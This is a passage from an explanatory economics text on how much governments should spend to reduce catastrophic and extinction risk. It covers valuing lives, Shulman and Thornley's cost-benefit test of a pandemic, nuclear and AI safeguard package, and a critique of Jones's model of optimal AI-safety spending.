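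Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and lowers extinction risk by one in a million. At the uniform American value, the benefit is $118 billion, so the safeguard easily passes a cost-benefit test. But on the 2024 income-adjusted figures, everyone together would pay only about $31 billion for it. However governments divided the bill, some people would be worse off by their own valuation. A safeguard that cost $20 billion would pass on either basis, and if everyone paid in proportion to income, everyone would gain.

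The moral and economic arguments conflict less here than in road safety or medicine, because a safeguard against extinction lowers everyone's risk by the same amount. Valuing every life at the world average of $3.76 million therefore gives the same total as valuing lives more highly in richer countries. Someone who insists on equal values can use this average and accept a lower total than a rich country's value would give, since equality requires a single value but not any particular one. People have to choose between equal and unequal values only when a catastrophe would kill a larger share of the population in some countries than in others.

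The choice of value per life depends partly on who pays. Some economists use equity weights, which give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person. The OECD leaves them out because it sees no agreement on whether or how to use them. If the weights are inversely proportional to income, and the value per life rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), income cancels out and everyone has the same value per life. That value is the American one if costs are measured in dollars taken from people with average American incomes, and $3.76 million if the dollars are taken from people with average world incomes. The uniform American figure is therefore easier to defend for a safeguard that Americans pay for than for one funded by a levy on every country. Americans would probably pay for safeguards on frontier AI at first, since most of the leading developers are American.

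This doesn't fully answer the objection. An American government willing to spend $50 billion on people in poor countries could spend it on vaccines or cash transfers instead, and the recipients might well prefer that.

### Who belongs to the present generation

Counting only the present generation requires choosing a date at which to count it. The basic formula counts everyone alive when the decision is made, but a catastrophe might come years later. About 60 million people die each year and 130 million are born. If the catastrophe is ten years away, roughly 600 million of today's 8.3 billion people will already have died of something else, leaving 7.7 billion to protect. Another 1.3 billion children will have been born since the decision, and counting them raises the total to about 9 billion.

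The difference is about 17% over ten years, which is small compared with the disagreement over price. Over fifty years it becomes large, because roughly half the people now alive will have died. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of extinction risk, uses the wider boundary, adding up the welfare of everyone born before extinction. In that model, the weight on future welfare falls each year by the death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. Counting only people alive at the time of the decision is equivalent to leaving out the birth rate.

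Philosophers who want to justify ignoring future people usually appeal to the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies peacefully a century from now. On a strict person-affecting view, the people who might have been born have lost nothing, because they never exist. If a virus kills everyone next year instead, billions of people lose decades of life. On the total view, which adds up all the wellbeing that ever exists, both endings are enormous losses.

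The person-affecting view excludes only people whom a catastrophe prevents from ever existing, so it does not require limiting the count to people now alive. A child born three years from now who dies in a catastrophe at age seven is harmed as much as any other victim, but present-generation accounting leaves that child out.

Both the person-affecting view and the total view have problems. A policy that uses up natural resources may also change who meets whom and which children are born. The people who later live with the shortages would not otherwise have existed, so it is difficult to explain, on a strict person-affecting view, what was wrong with the policy. The total view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh grants that the total view has difficulties, but finds it hard to believe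 that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

Someone who agrees with Leigh can still use the present-generation sum as a lower bound, since any positive value for future lives would raise it. Leaving future lives out also avoids an argument about how to discount them. Discounting can lead to strange results. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

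The bound fails for anyone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Leigh cites the philosopher O'Brien, who argues that the total welfare of animals on Earth may already be negative but adds that future humans might reduce that suffering. The bound also accounts only for leaving out future people, so the sum can still be too high if the value per life is too high.

Adjusting for age changes the total less than any of the choices above. Before 2004 the EPA tried a lower value for older people in its analyses of some air pollution rules, and the dispute over this "senior discount" made American agencies wary of the idea. Some studies find that the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, but the OECD considers the pattern too uncertain to use. In 2012 it recommended valuing children at 1.5 to 2 times the adult figure, but it dropped that advice in 2025. About three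 in ten people are under 18, so doubling their value would raise the world total by about 30%. Halving the value for people over 65, who make up about a tenth of the population, would lower it by about 5%.

### Why each country pays too little

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes human survival as a global public good. If one country pays to lower extinction risk, every country benefits. So each government has a reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories or stronger controls on AI.

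Leigh also blames underinvestment on future generations' inability to vote or bargain. That reason no longer applies if only people now alive count, but free-riding would still lead to too little spending.

The effect of free-riding depends on how much the safeguard costs. Suppose three safeguards would each lower extinction risk by one in a million. The first costs $3 billion. Its benefit to the United States is $4.9 billion, so the United States would gain even if it paid the full cost. Britain would then have no selfish reason to contribute, so free-riding affects who pays. The second costs $10 billion. Its benefit to the world is about $31 billion when the value of a life is adjusted for income, but no country would gain by paying for it alone, so free-riding may prevent it from being built. The third costs $50 billion and passes a cost-benefit test only if every life is valued at the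 American figure.

Sharing the cost can rescue the second. A country gains from joining if

its share of the cost × total cost < benefit to its own residents

Americans receive about 15% of the world's income-adjusted benefit. If they also pay 15% of the $10 billion, they spend $1.5 billion and gain $4.9 billion. To break even, the United States would need the safeguard to lower the risk by about 2 in a million if it paid the whole bill, but only 0.3 in a million if it paid 15%. Britain, at its own official value, could contribute up to about $204 million, or 2% of the bill, and still gain.

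An agreement on these terms would benefit every member, but each would gain more by staying out while the others went ahead. Competition makes the problem worse. Leigh points out that a more capable AI system brings profit or strategic advantage to whoever builds it, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals. A country that restrains its own developers must also worry that other countries won't restrain theirs.

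Leigh suggests that a country of Australia's size should specialise, for example in biosecurity or in evaluating AI systems, and share the results through the international network of AI safety institutes. Small contributions of this kind can justify their cost even if a government counts only the lives of its own residents. On that basis, a British programme costing £50 million would break even if it lowered extinction risk by about one in three million.

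## Testing a package of safeguards: a national cost-benefit analysis

Even a government that counts only benefits to its own residents may find expensive safeguards worth buying. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, calculates the costs and benefits for the United States. When they issued it as a working paper in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They had posted an earlier version on an online forum for effective altruists in March 2023. Readers there disputed several steps, and they revised the paper for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection.

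Shulman and Thornley wanted to show that the interests of Americans now alive are reason enough for safeguards against global catastrophes. Many longtermists, by which they mean people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, argue for safeguards on behalf of future generations. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters over ten years.

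### The risk over ten years

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so Shulman and Thornley borrow estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice* (2020). For the next hundred years, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

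0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the fewer than 9 billion people alive, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. The authors call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but it is closer to eight times based on the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite.

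Ord's three estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The AI figure includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so some of that 10% may involve few deaths. The pandemic figure understates the risk of mass death because it leaves out plagues that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. For nuclear war, the authors assume that a full-scale exchange would kill at least 5 billion people. They cite an estimate that the resulting famine would kill 5.5 billion on average, though Shulman expects fewer deaths, still in the billions. They also concede that the worst of the AI and pandemic risk may be more than a decade away.

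These doubts matter less than they seem to, because the benefit calculation uses only the fall in risk, not the 17% starting level. The starting level only helps a reader judge whether a reduction of that size is believable. The same applies to later attempts such as *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, which starts from forecasting tournament results.

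### What $400 billion would buy

Most of the package is biological. Its largest item is the Biden administration's 2023 budget request for pandemic preparedness, $88.2 billion over five years, which the analysis doubles to cover ten. The money would pay for better protective equipment and for prototype vaccines against the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. The package also includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test waterways and sewage for genetic material that is becoming suspiciously common. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention adds $80 million a year.

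The authors budget up to $10 billion for nuclear measures, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. They budget up to another $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, or about $1 billion a year, which is at least ten times what they thought the world was spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The whole package comes to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

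They then assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points (pp), or 1 in 1,000. The rest is multiplication:

0.1 pp × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 pp off each American's risk of death

0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 deaths prevented on average

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and nobody became safer until the decade ended. The $7 million VSL is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation published in 2021. With these cautious inputs, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost.

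Some of the $646 billion would go to people born during the decade. The authors estimate that Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035, so they attribute about $517 billion to this group, still more than the package costs. Counting lives instead of life-years would give this group a larger share, because those born during the decade would be small children, who have the most years to lose.

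The result depends partly on the definition of a global catastrophe. A reader asked why the threshold was 5 billion deaths when other authors set it lower. Thornley, who comments on the forum as EJT, answered that this threshold is enough by itself to bring the benefit-cost ratio above 1. With a threshold of 1 billion, the authors could assume only that each catastrophe kills one person in nine. Lowering the risk by 0.1 pp would then be worth about $129 billion, and the package would have to lower it by 0.31 pp to justify its cost.

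Shulman and Thornley also check the result against a cost-effectiveness threshold used in medicine. American analysts often consider a treatment good value if it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. That threshold dates from the 1990s, and adjusting it for inflation and growth would now put it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, the package costs more than it is worth, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still be worth funding.

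Their own best guess is much more favourable, with a benefit of about $8.05 trillion, just over 20 times the cost. They think a cut in risk of 0.5 pp is more realistic than 0.1 pp, and they would use the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%. Most of the improvement comes from the bigger cut in risk, which multiplies the benefit by five but has the least evidence behind it. The higher VSL multiplies the benefit by 1.7, and the lower discount rate by about 1.5.

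Other readers thought a 7% discount rate was indefensible. The economist Daniel Bressler pointed out on the forum that the White House budget office had proposed a rate of 1.7% three weeks after the paper appeared. That change alone would raise the cautious estimate of the benefit to $1.07 trillion. But the EPA's 2026 turbine analysis used 3% and 7%, so an American official might still have to show that a safeguard passes a cost-benefit test at 7%.

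### Taking the package apart

On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Ord replied on the forum that a government doesn't have to buy the whole package. If the average ratio of benefits to costs is only 1.6, the weaker parts probably cost more than they are worth, and an official who followed cost-benefit analysis would fund only the better parts.

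The table applies this to the paper's figures. It shows how much each part of the package would have to lower the risk to pay for itself, using the cautious inputs, and compares that reduction with Ord's estimate of the risk, converted to a ten-year period.

| Part | Ten-year cost | Break-even cut in risk | Ord's risk for a decade | Share of that risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | $299.6 billion | 1 in 2,200 | 0.30% | 15% |
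| Nuclear | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1.05% | 0.15% |

The AI part of the package is by far the easiest to justify. To be worth its cost, it has to remove about 1/700 of the risk that Ord attributes to AI. If Ord's estimate were 100 times too high, the AI part would have to remove about 15% of the actual risk. The biological part has to remove the same share of pandemic risk if Ord's estimate of that risk is exactly right. The package as a whole looks marginal because of the biological measures, which account for 94% of the itemised cost.

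Shulman and Thornley also defend the biological spending without forecasting an unprecedented event. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total. If pandemics that bad strike about once a century, the risk is around 1% a year. Cutting it by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and the biological measures cost just under $30 billion. The once-a-century figure rests on only one or two pandemics, but that is better evidence than anyone has for the probability of a plague that kills 5 billion people.

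Thornley agreed that Ord's point about averages was important, and added that with less cautious inputs each part would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test by itself. The moderator who featured the paper on the forum worried that if Congress funded only some of a package, it might drop the part that provided most of the benefit. On these figures, that part would be the AI research, which is also one of the cheapest items.

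### One world in a thousand

The results above depend on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of this figure would take more room than a chapter allows, so they offer a thought experiment instead. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. Each possibility occurs as often as the evidence warrants, so if a Democrat has a 55% chance of being the next president, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package prevents a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call "a low bar".

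Describing a probability as a share of worlds adds no evidence for it, but it helps a reader see what the claim involves. On Ord's estimates, 18 or 19 worlds in every 1,000 suffer a global catastrophe this decade, and the package has to save one of them. That seems plausible for $400 billion. If the true risk is ten times lower, fewer than two worlds in 1,000 are in danger and the package has to save more than half of them, which doesn't seem plausible.

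The figure must also be net of any risk the safeguards add. A change in nuclear posture, for instance, might lead a rival to miscalculate and so cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

The paper's preferred figure of 0.5 pp would require the package to save five of the 18 or 19 worlds, over a quarter. Even if the biological measures removed all the pandemic risk Ord estimates, they would contribute only 0.3 pp. Either the remaining 0.2 pp comes from the $20 billion spent on AI and nuclear war, or the biological measures also prevent many plagues that Ord's figure leaves out. Both are possible, but the paper doesn't show how much of the 0.5 pp comes from each part of the package.

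Ord warned that government analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on a guess like this. Thornley agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem, but replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Bias is hard to rule out, however, because people who study a danger and design measures against it may well overrate both, and nobody has a track record of prevented global catastrophes to check them against. Bressler suggested the break-even approach for such cases. Draft American guidance at the time recommended it for catastrophes whose probability is hard to assess, and officials using it would not have to defend one specific estimate in court.

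### How high a ratio governments want

A benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 may not persuade a finance ministry even if every input is right. A commenter called weeatquince, who had worked in the British government, thought 3 to 1 a reasonable minimum, because governments carry out even good projects badly and the public would often rather keep the money. They also cited research that put the average return on public health programmes at about 8 to 1. A ministry with many projects like that would get more for its money by funding them than by funding one that returns 1.6.

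Thornley answered that the ratio of 1.6 came from testing how cautious the assumptions could be while the package still passed. Thornley thought more reasonable assumptions would give a ratio above 5 and perhaps above 10. The authors then wrote a new paragraph for the paper with the less cautious ratios. Thornley's reply is fair for the discount rate and the VSL, where the authors had chosen figures at the unfavourable end of official ranges, but weaker for the cut in risk, which has no official range.

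Ord's other objection was that the result doesn't carry over to smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and a much lower official value for preventing a death, and Ord reckoned that the same package would fail the cost-benefit test there by a factor of about 25. That looks too pessimistic, because Ord compared British values with the $11.8 million figure, while the cautious calculation uses $7 million. At the HSE's value per life and its discount rate for safety benefits, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about £75 billion ($98 billion) to Britain, so the package would fail by a factor of about four. The AI part alone would still pass if it lowered the risk by 1 in 9,000.

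Thornley suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord answered that treaties are hard to agree on even when every party would gain, and that relying on them would weaken the argument. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as a hopeful precedent. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, American analysts had found that the United States would gain by acting alone and would gain more if others joined. The same is true of the AI part of the package, but the United States would not gain by acting alone on a $1 trillion programme with the same effect as the whole package.

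Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points prevents 5 million deaths worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is far less than American safety rules cost per life saved, but the best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. One commenter noted that the paper gives donors who care only about people now alive no reason to prefer catastrophe prevention to these charities.

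### What voters will accept

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should want governments to follow this kind of analysis and go no further. They argue that a government that went further, and treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, could justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and are trained to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it.

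Ord denied that longtermism requires governments to sacrifice present people without limit for the sake of future people. He argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may take from one group to benefit another, just as people who value foreigners equally don't conclude that they must give them everything. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output. He compared this with the $400 billion package, which he put at 2% of a year's American output. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years, so the package would cost about 0.2% of output a year.

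Thornley granted that some longtermist arguments don't lead to extreme sacrifices, but said they give officials no rule for how far a measure must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to deserve funding. Cost-benefit analysis provides that rule, and Thornley has the stronger argument on this point. Ord's 1% budget sounds sensible, but it includes no method for deciding when to stop spending.

Ord also disliked the word "unacceptable". He thought elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public is ready, as some did against slavery, and that the real obstacle was therefore feasibility. He gave the example of a $10 million safety measure that prevents a tenth of a death on average. At $100 million per life, the measure is wasteful, but he thought nobody would call it undemocratic. Thornley conceded the example and narrowed the claim to policies whose cost exceeds what citizens would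 pay by both a large factor and a large total. He did not object to campaigners trying to change what citizens are willing to pay.

The paper's second claim is that longtermists would lose little by this restraint. Many of the measures that would most reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save the lives of people now alive, so a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. Further spending would then achieve less, partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and an early-warning network would halve the second, either alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. But once the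 network exists, the safer laboratories would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

The arithmetic is right, but someone who thinks extinction would be an overwhelming loss will still find it enormously valuable to remove the last quarter of a percentage point of risk, even if that is small compared with what the government has already removed. The claim also assumes that cost-benefit analysis would justify funding most of the good measures. Ord doubted this. He expected it to support a notably more modest package in the United States and a much more modest one in Britain, which would leave longtermist arguments with more to add.

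### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Some safeguards would do little for people now alive. The main example is a refuge, a large and well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe. It would save only a few of the people now alive, so the VSL gives almost no reason to build one. But for anyone who cares about future generations, a refuge could be among the best things to buy, since a small group of survivors might be enough to rebuild.

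Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges on the basis of citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount they would give up to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from Sunstein and another legal scholar, Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son. American agencies have used it before. When the Department of Justice required public buildings to be more accessible to wheelchair users, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay an average of pennies each. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend 330 million × $5, or $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

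Economists' standard objection to counting altruism is that people who care about their neighbours care about the taxes those neighbours pay as well as the benefits they receive, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for today's refuges, so they bear no cost that would offset their benefit.

Refuges may also be less of a special case than the paper suggests. One commenter guessed that $1 billion would buy significant protection, and Thornley agreed that refuges need not be an extreme burden by themselves. Another commenter observed that a remote island can serve as a refuge for everyone who lives there, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count them all.

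Under this scheme, longtermists would persuade citizens to care more about the future, and governments would then spend what citizens were willing to pay. The authors want longtermists to commit to that limit in private lobbying as well as in public. Otherwise, they fear, voters will suspect that longtermists would sacrifice the living if given power, and will keep them out of it. The authors are hopeful about persuasion and cite a survey on how bad extinction would be, though it did not cover what people would pay to prevent it. In the survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

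## How much spending is optimal

On cautious inputs, the package that Shulman and Thornley tested brings a benefit of $646 billion. As Ord's objection about its weaker parts implies, that doesn't make $400 billion the right amount to spend. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the benefit is spread like this:

| Spending | Benefit it buys | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | $400 billion | $300 billion |
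| Second $100 billion | $150 billion | $350 billion |
| Third $100 billion | $60 billion | $310 billion |
| Fourth $100 billion | $36 billion | $246 billion |

The $400 billion package still returns 1.6 times its cost, but a government would do better to stop at $200 billion. If the third and fourth $100 billion had each bought $120 billion of benefit, the government should have spent at least the full $400 billion. Spending is optimal when the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. To find that total, an analyst has to know how much the risk falls at every level of spending, whereas a pass-or-fail test requires knowing this for only one level.

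In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a curve for how spending reduces AI risk and solves for the optimal total. Jones, an economist at Stanford, had earlier asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Here he takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

### The last dollar

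Jones imagines one representative person who stands for the whole population. During a period of several years this person has income y, spends x of it on safeguards and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period there is a single moment of danger at which everybody dies with probability δ(x). Anyone who survives it lives out a normal life. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

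u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount for having to wait for it. V covers only the person's own life, so future generations have no weight.

Spending one more dollar on safeguards means giving up the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought, which economists write as u′(c). In return the risk falls a little, by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. At the best level of spending the loss equals the gain:

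u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Economists call this the first-order condition. Dividing both sides by u′(c) converts satisfaction into money and gives the break-even rule for a single dollar. If a life is worth $10 million, the last dollar each person spends must lower everyone's risk by one in ten million.

Jones rearranges the condition into a product of three factors. If s is the share of income spent on safeguards, then

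s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is whatever remains at that level of spending. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years. Jones suggests a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending removes a ten-thousandth of the risk. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

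Only the value of life has much evidence behind it. Jones offers the 0.01 as something that "seems plausible".

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the large numbers by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that if many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

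The value of a statistical life would have justified greater spending against the pandemic. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, about a third of GDP per head. Before the death toll was known, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had used a similar model with a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

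Jones admits that nobody thinks the 4% was optimal, and that the pandemic was short. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the lost output, not the risk that the lost output removed. The price per unit of safety depends on how many more people would have died if everyone had carried on as normal, and neither figure includes that number.

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered their own risk most, and that governments could vaccinate their own citizens first. Protection against extinction can't be limited to the people who pay for it. The pandemic is good evidence that people will make large sacrifices when they are afraid of dying, but weaker evidence of what they would pay for a safeguard that protects strangers as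 much as themselves.

### An assumed curve and its results

To get beyond the rough product, Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The removable part shrinks exponentially as spending rises, at a rate set by α, so each further dollar removes less than the one before.

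In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. The life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million today. The danger arrives after ten years, when that person will have only 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million and discounts it at 1% a year. The resulting value equals about 120 years of consumption.

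On these assumptions he finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States that would be nearly $5 trillion a year. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If the risk is 1% but only a fifth of it can be removed, the share is 5.9%. If the danger is twenty years away, the annual share falls to 10.2%, because the spending has more years to build up.

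Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which solved the problem 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. He varied the risk (0 to 2%), the share of it that could be removed (0 to 100%), the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0 to 99%), the value of life ($5 million to $15 million) and the wait (5 to 20 years). Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

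Jones's baseline assumptions lead to optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP, while the 8.1% comes from the simulations. The two are easy to confuse because Jones's conclusion lists the baseline assumptions about effectiveness and then gives the answer as "more than 8% of GDP each year". Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, correctly attributes the figure to the simulations and also reports Jones's more cautious claim that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

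The average is taken over what people would spend in each of the 10 million runs if they knew that run described the real world. A government has to pick one sum without knowing which run does, so the average isn't a recommendation either.

### Checking the units

The baseline result looks odd when applied to one American. GDP per head is about $85,000, so 15.8% of it is $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That spending lowers the person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, roughly a quarter of what the supposedly optimal plan costs.

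Jones does not make this comparison, and neither do the two economists whose comments on the paper appear in this section. The check is this text's own. But the paper's figures are enough to confirm it. Jones calculates that people would pay 0.6 of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk:

half of the 1% risk × 120 years of consumption = 0.6 years

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, and it leaves a third of the removable risk in place.

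The problem seems to be the length of the period. Jones sets income for the period equal to 1, and the period lasts ten years, so he counts a year's GDP as one tenth when he calculates the effectiveness of spending. But he enters the value of life as 180, or about 120 after the adjustments, measured in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, the adjusted value should be about 12, so the equation overstates the benefit of spending by a factor of ten.

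With the baseline numbers, Jones's condition for the best share x is

e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

and x = 0.158 solves it, which reproduces the published 15.8%. Putting both sides into the same units divides the 4.23 by ten:

e^(6.93x) = 0.42 × (1 − x)²

At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.42. As x grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the two are never equal. The first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety and every later dollar buys less, so the optimal amount to spend is zero.

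The units also match if the programme is treated as a single year of spending. Then 120 is the right value of life, but a year's GDP counts as 1 instead of one tenth, so each unit of spending is one tenth as effective as in Jones's equation. The first dollar again buys safety worth 42 cents.

The factor is exactly ten in the baseline, so Jones's answer for a given risk is correct for a risk ten times as large. The table gives the recalculated results. Jones does not report the cases in the last two rows.

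| Case | Jones's best share of GDP each year | What the first dollar buys in matched units | Best share in matched units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |
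| 5% risk | – | $2.12 | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | – | $4.23 | 15.8% |

With everything else at baseline, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%. But the model treats GDP and consumption as equal, while American GDP per head is about one and a half times consumption. Accounting for this difference raises the threshold in dollar terms to about 3.6%.

Averaging over Jones's uncertainty still doesn't justify the spending. If a government has to choose one sum for all the worlds in his simulation, the first dollar buys safety worth 52 cents on average.

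The recalculation also undermines Jones's claim that even a selfish perspective justifies large spending, so that future people can be left out of the argument. In matched units, none of his reported cases that count only people now alive justifies any spending. The only case that does adds a single future generation as large as the present one.

The rough estimate in his introduction still holds, and its units are correct. He reasons that people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is a little over one year's GDP per head, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over two decades. But this is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, and the baseline plan removes only a third of it.

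Jones has kept the calibration since the January 2025 draft and used it again in slides from August 2025. The abstract of his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. He mentions no correction in the slides or the abstract.

### How good are the first dollars?

None of this shows that governments should spend nothing on AI safety. Whether the optimal amount is zero depends on how much risk the cheapest measures remove, and on Jones's curve they remove very little. He set the curve by guessing that spending an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion for the United States, would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has any experience of spending on that scale. He then used an exponential formula to calculate the effect of smaller amounts. Under that formula, the first dollar is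 only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in the first $31 trillion.

On Jones's baseline curve, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion would reduce risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. They assumed that their package would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, about twelve times as much. The two figures needn't match, because the package is mostly for pandemics, but the difference is large enough to determine whether Jones is right that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified. If safeguards on AI were ten times as effective as in Jones's baseline, so that a tenth of a year's GDP removed half of the removable risk, the best plan in matched units would be to spend about 2% of GDP a year for ten years, even with a risk of only 1%, and Jones's claim would hold.

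A smaller improvement would justify some spending. The first dollar breaks even if a year's GDP would remove 81% of the removable risk instead of 50%.

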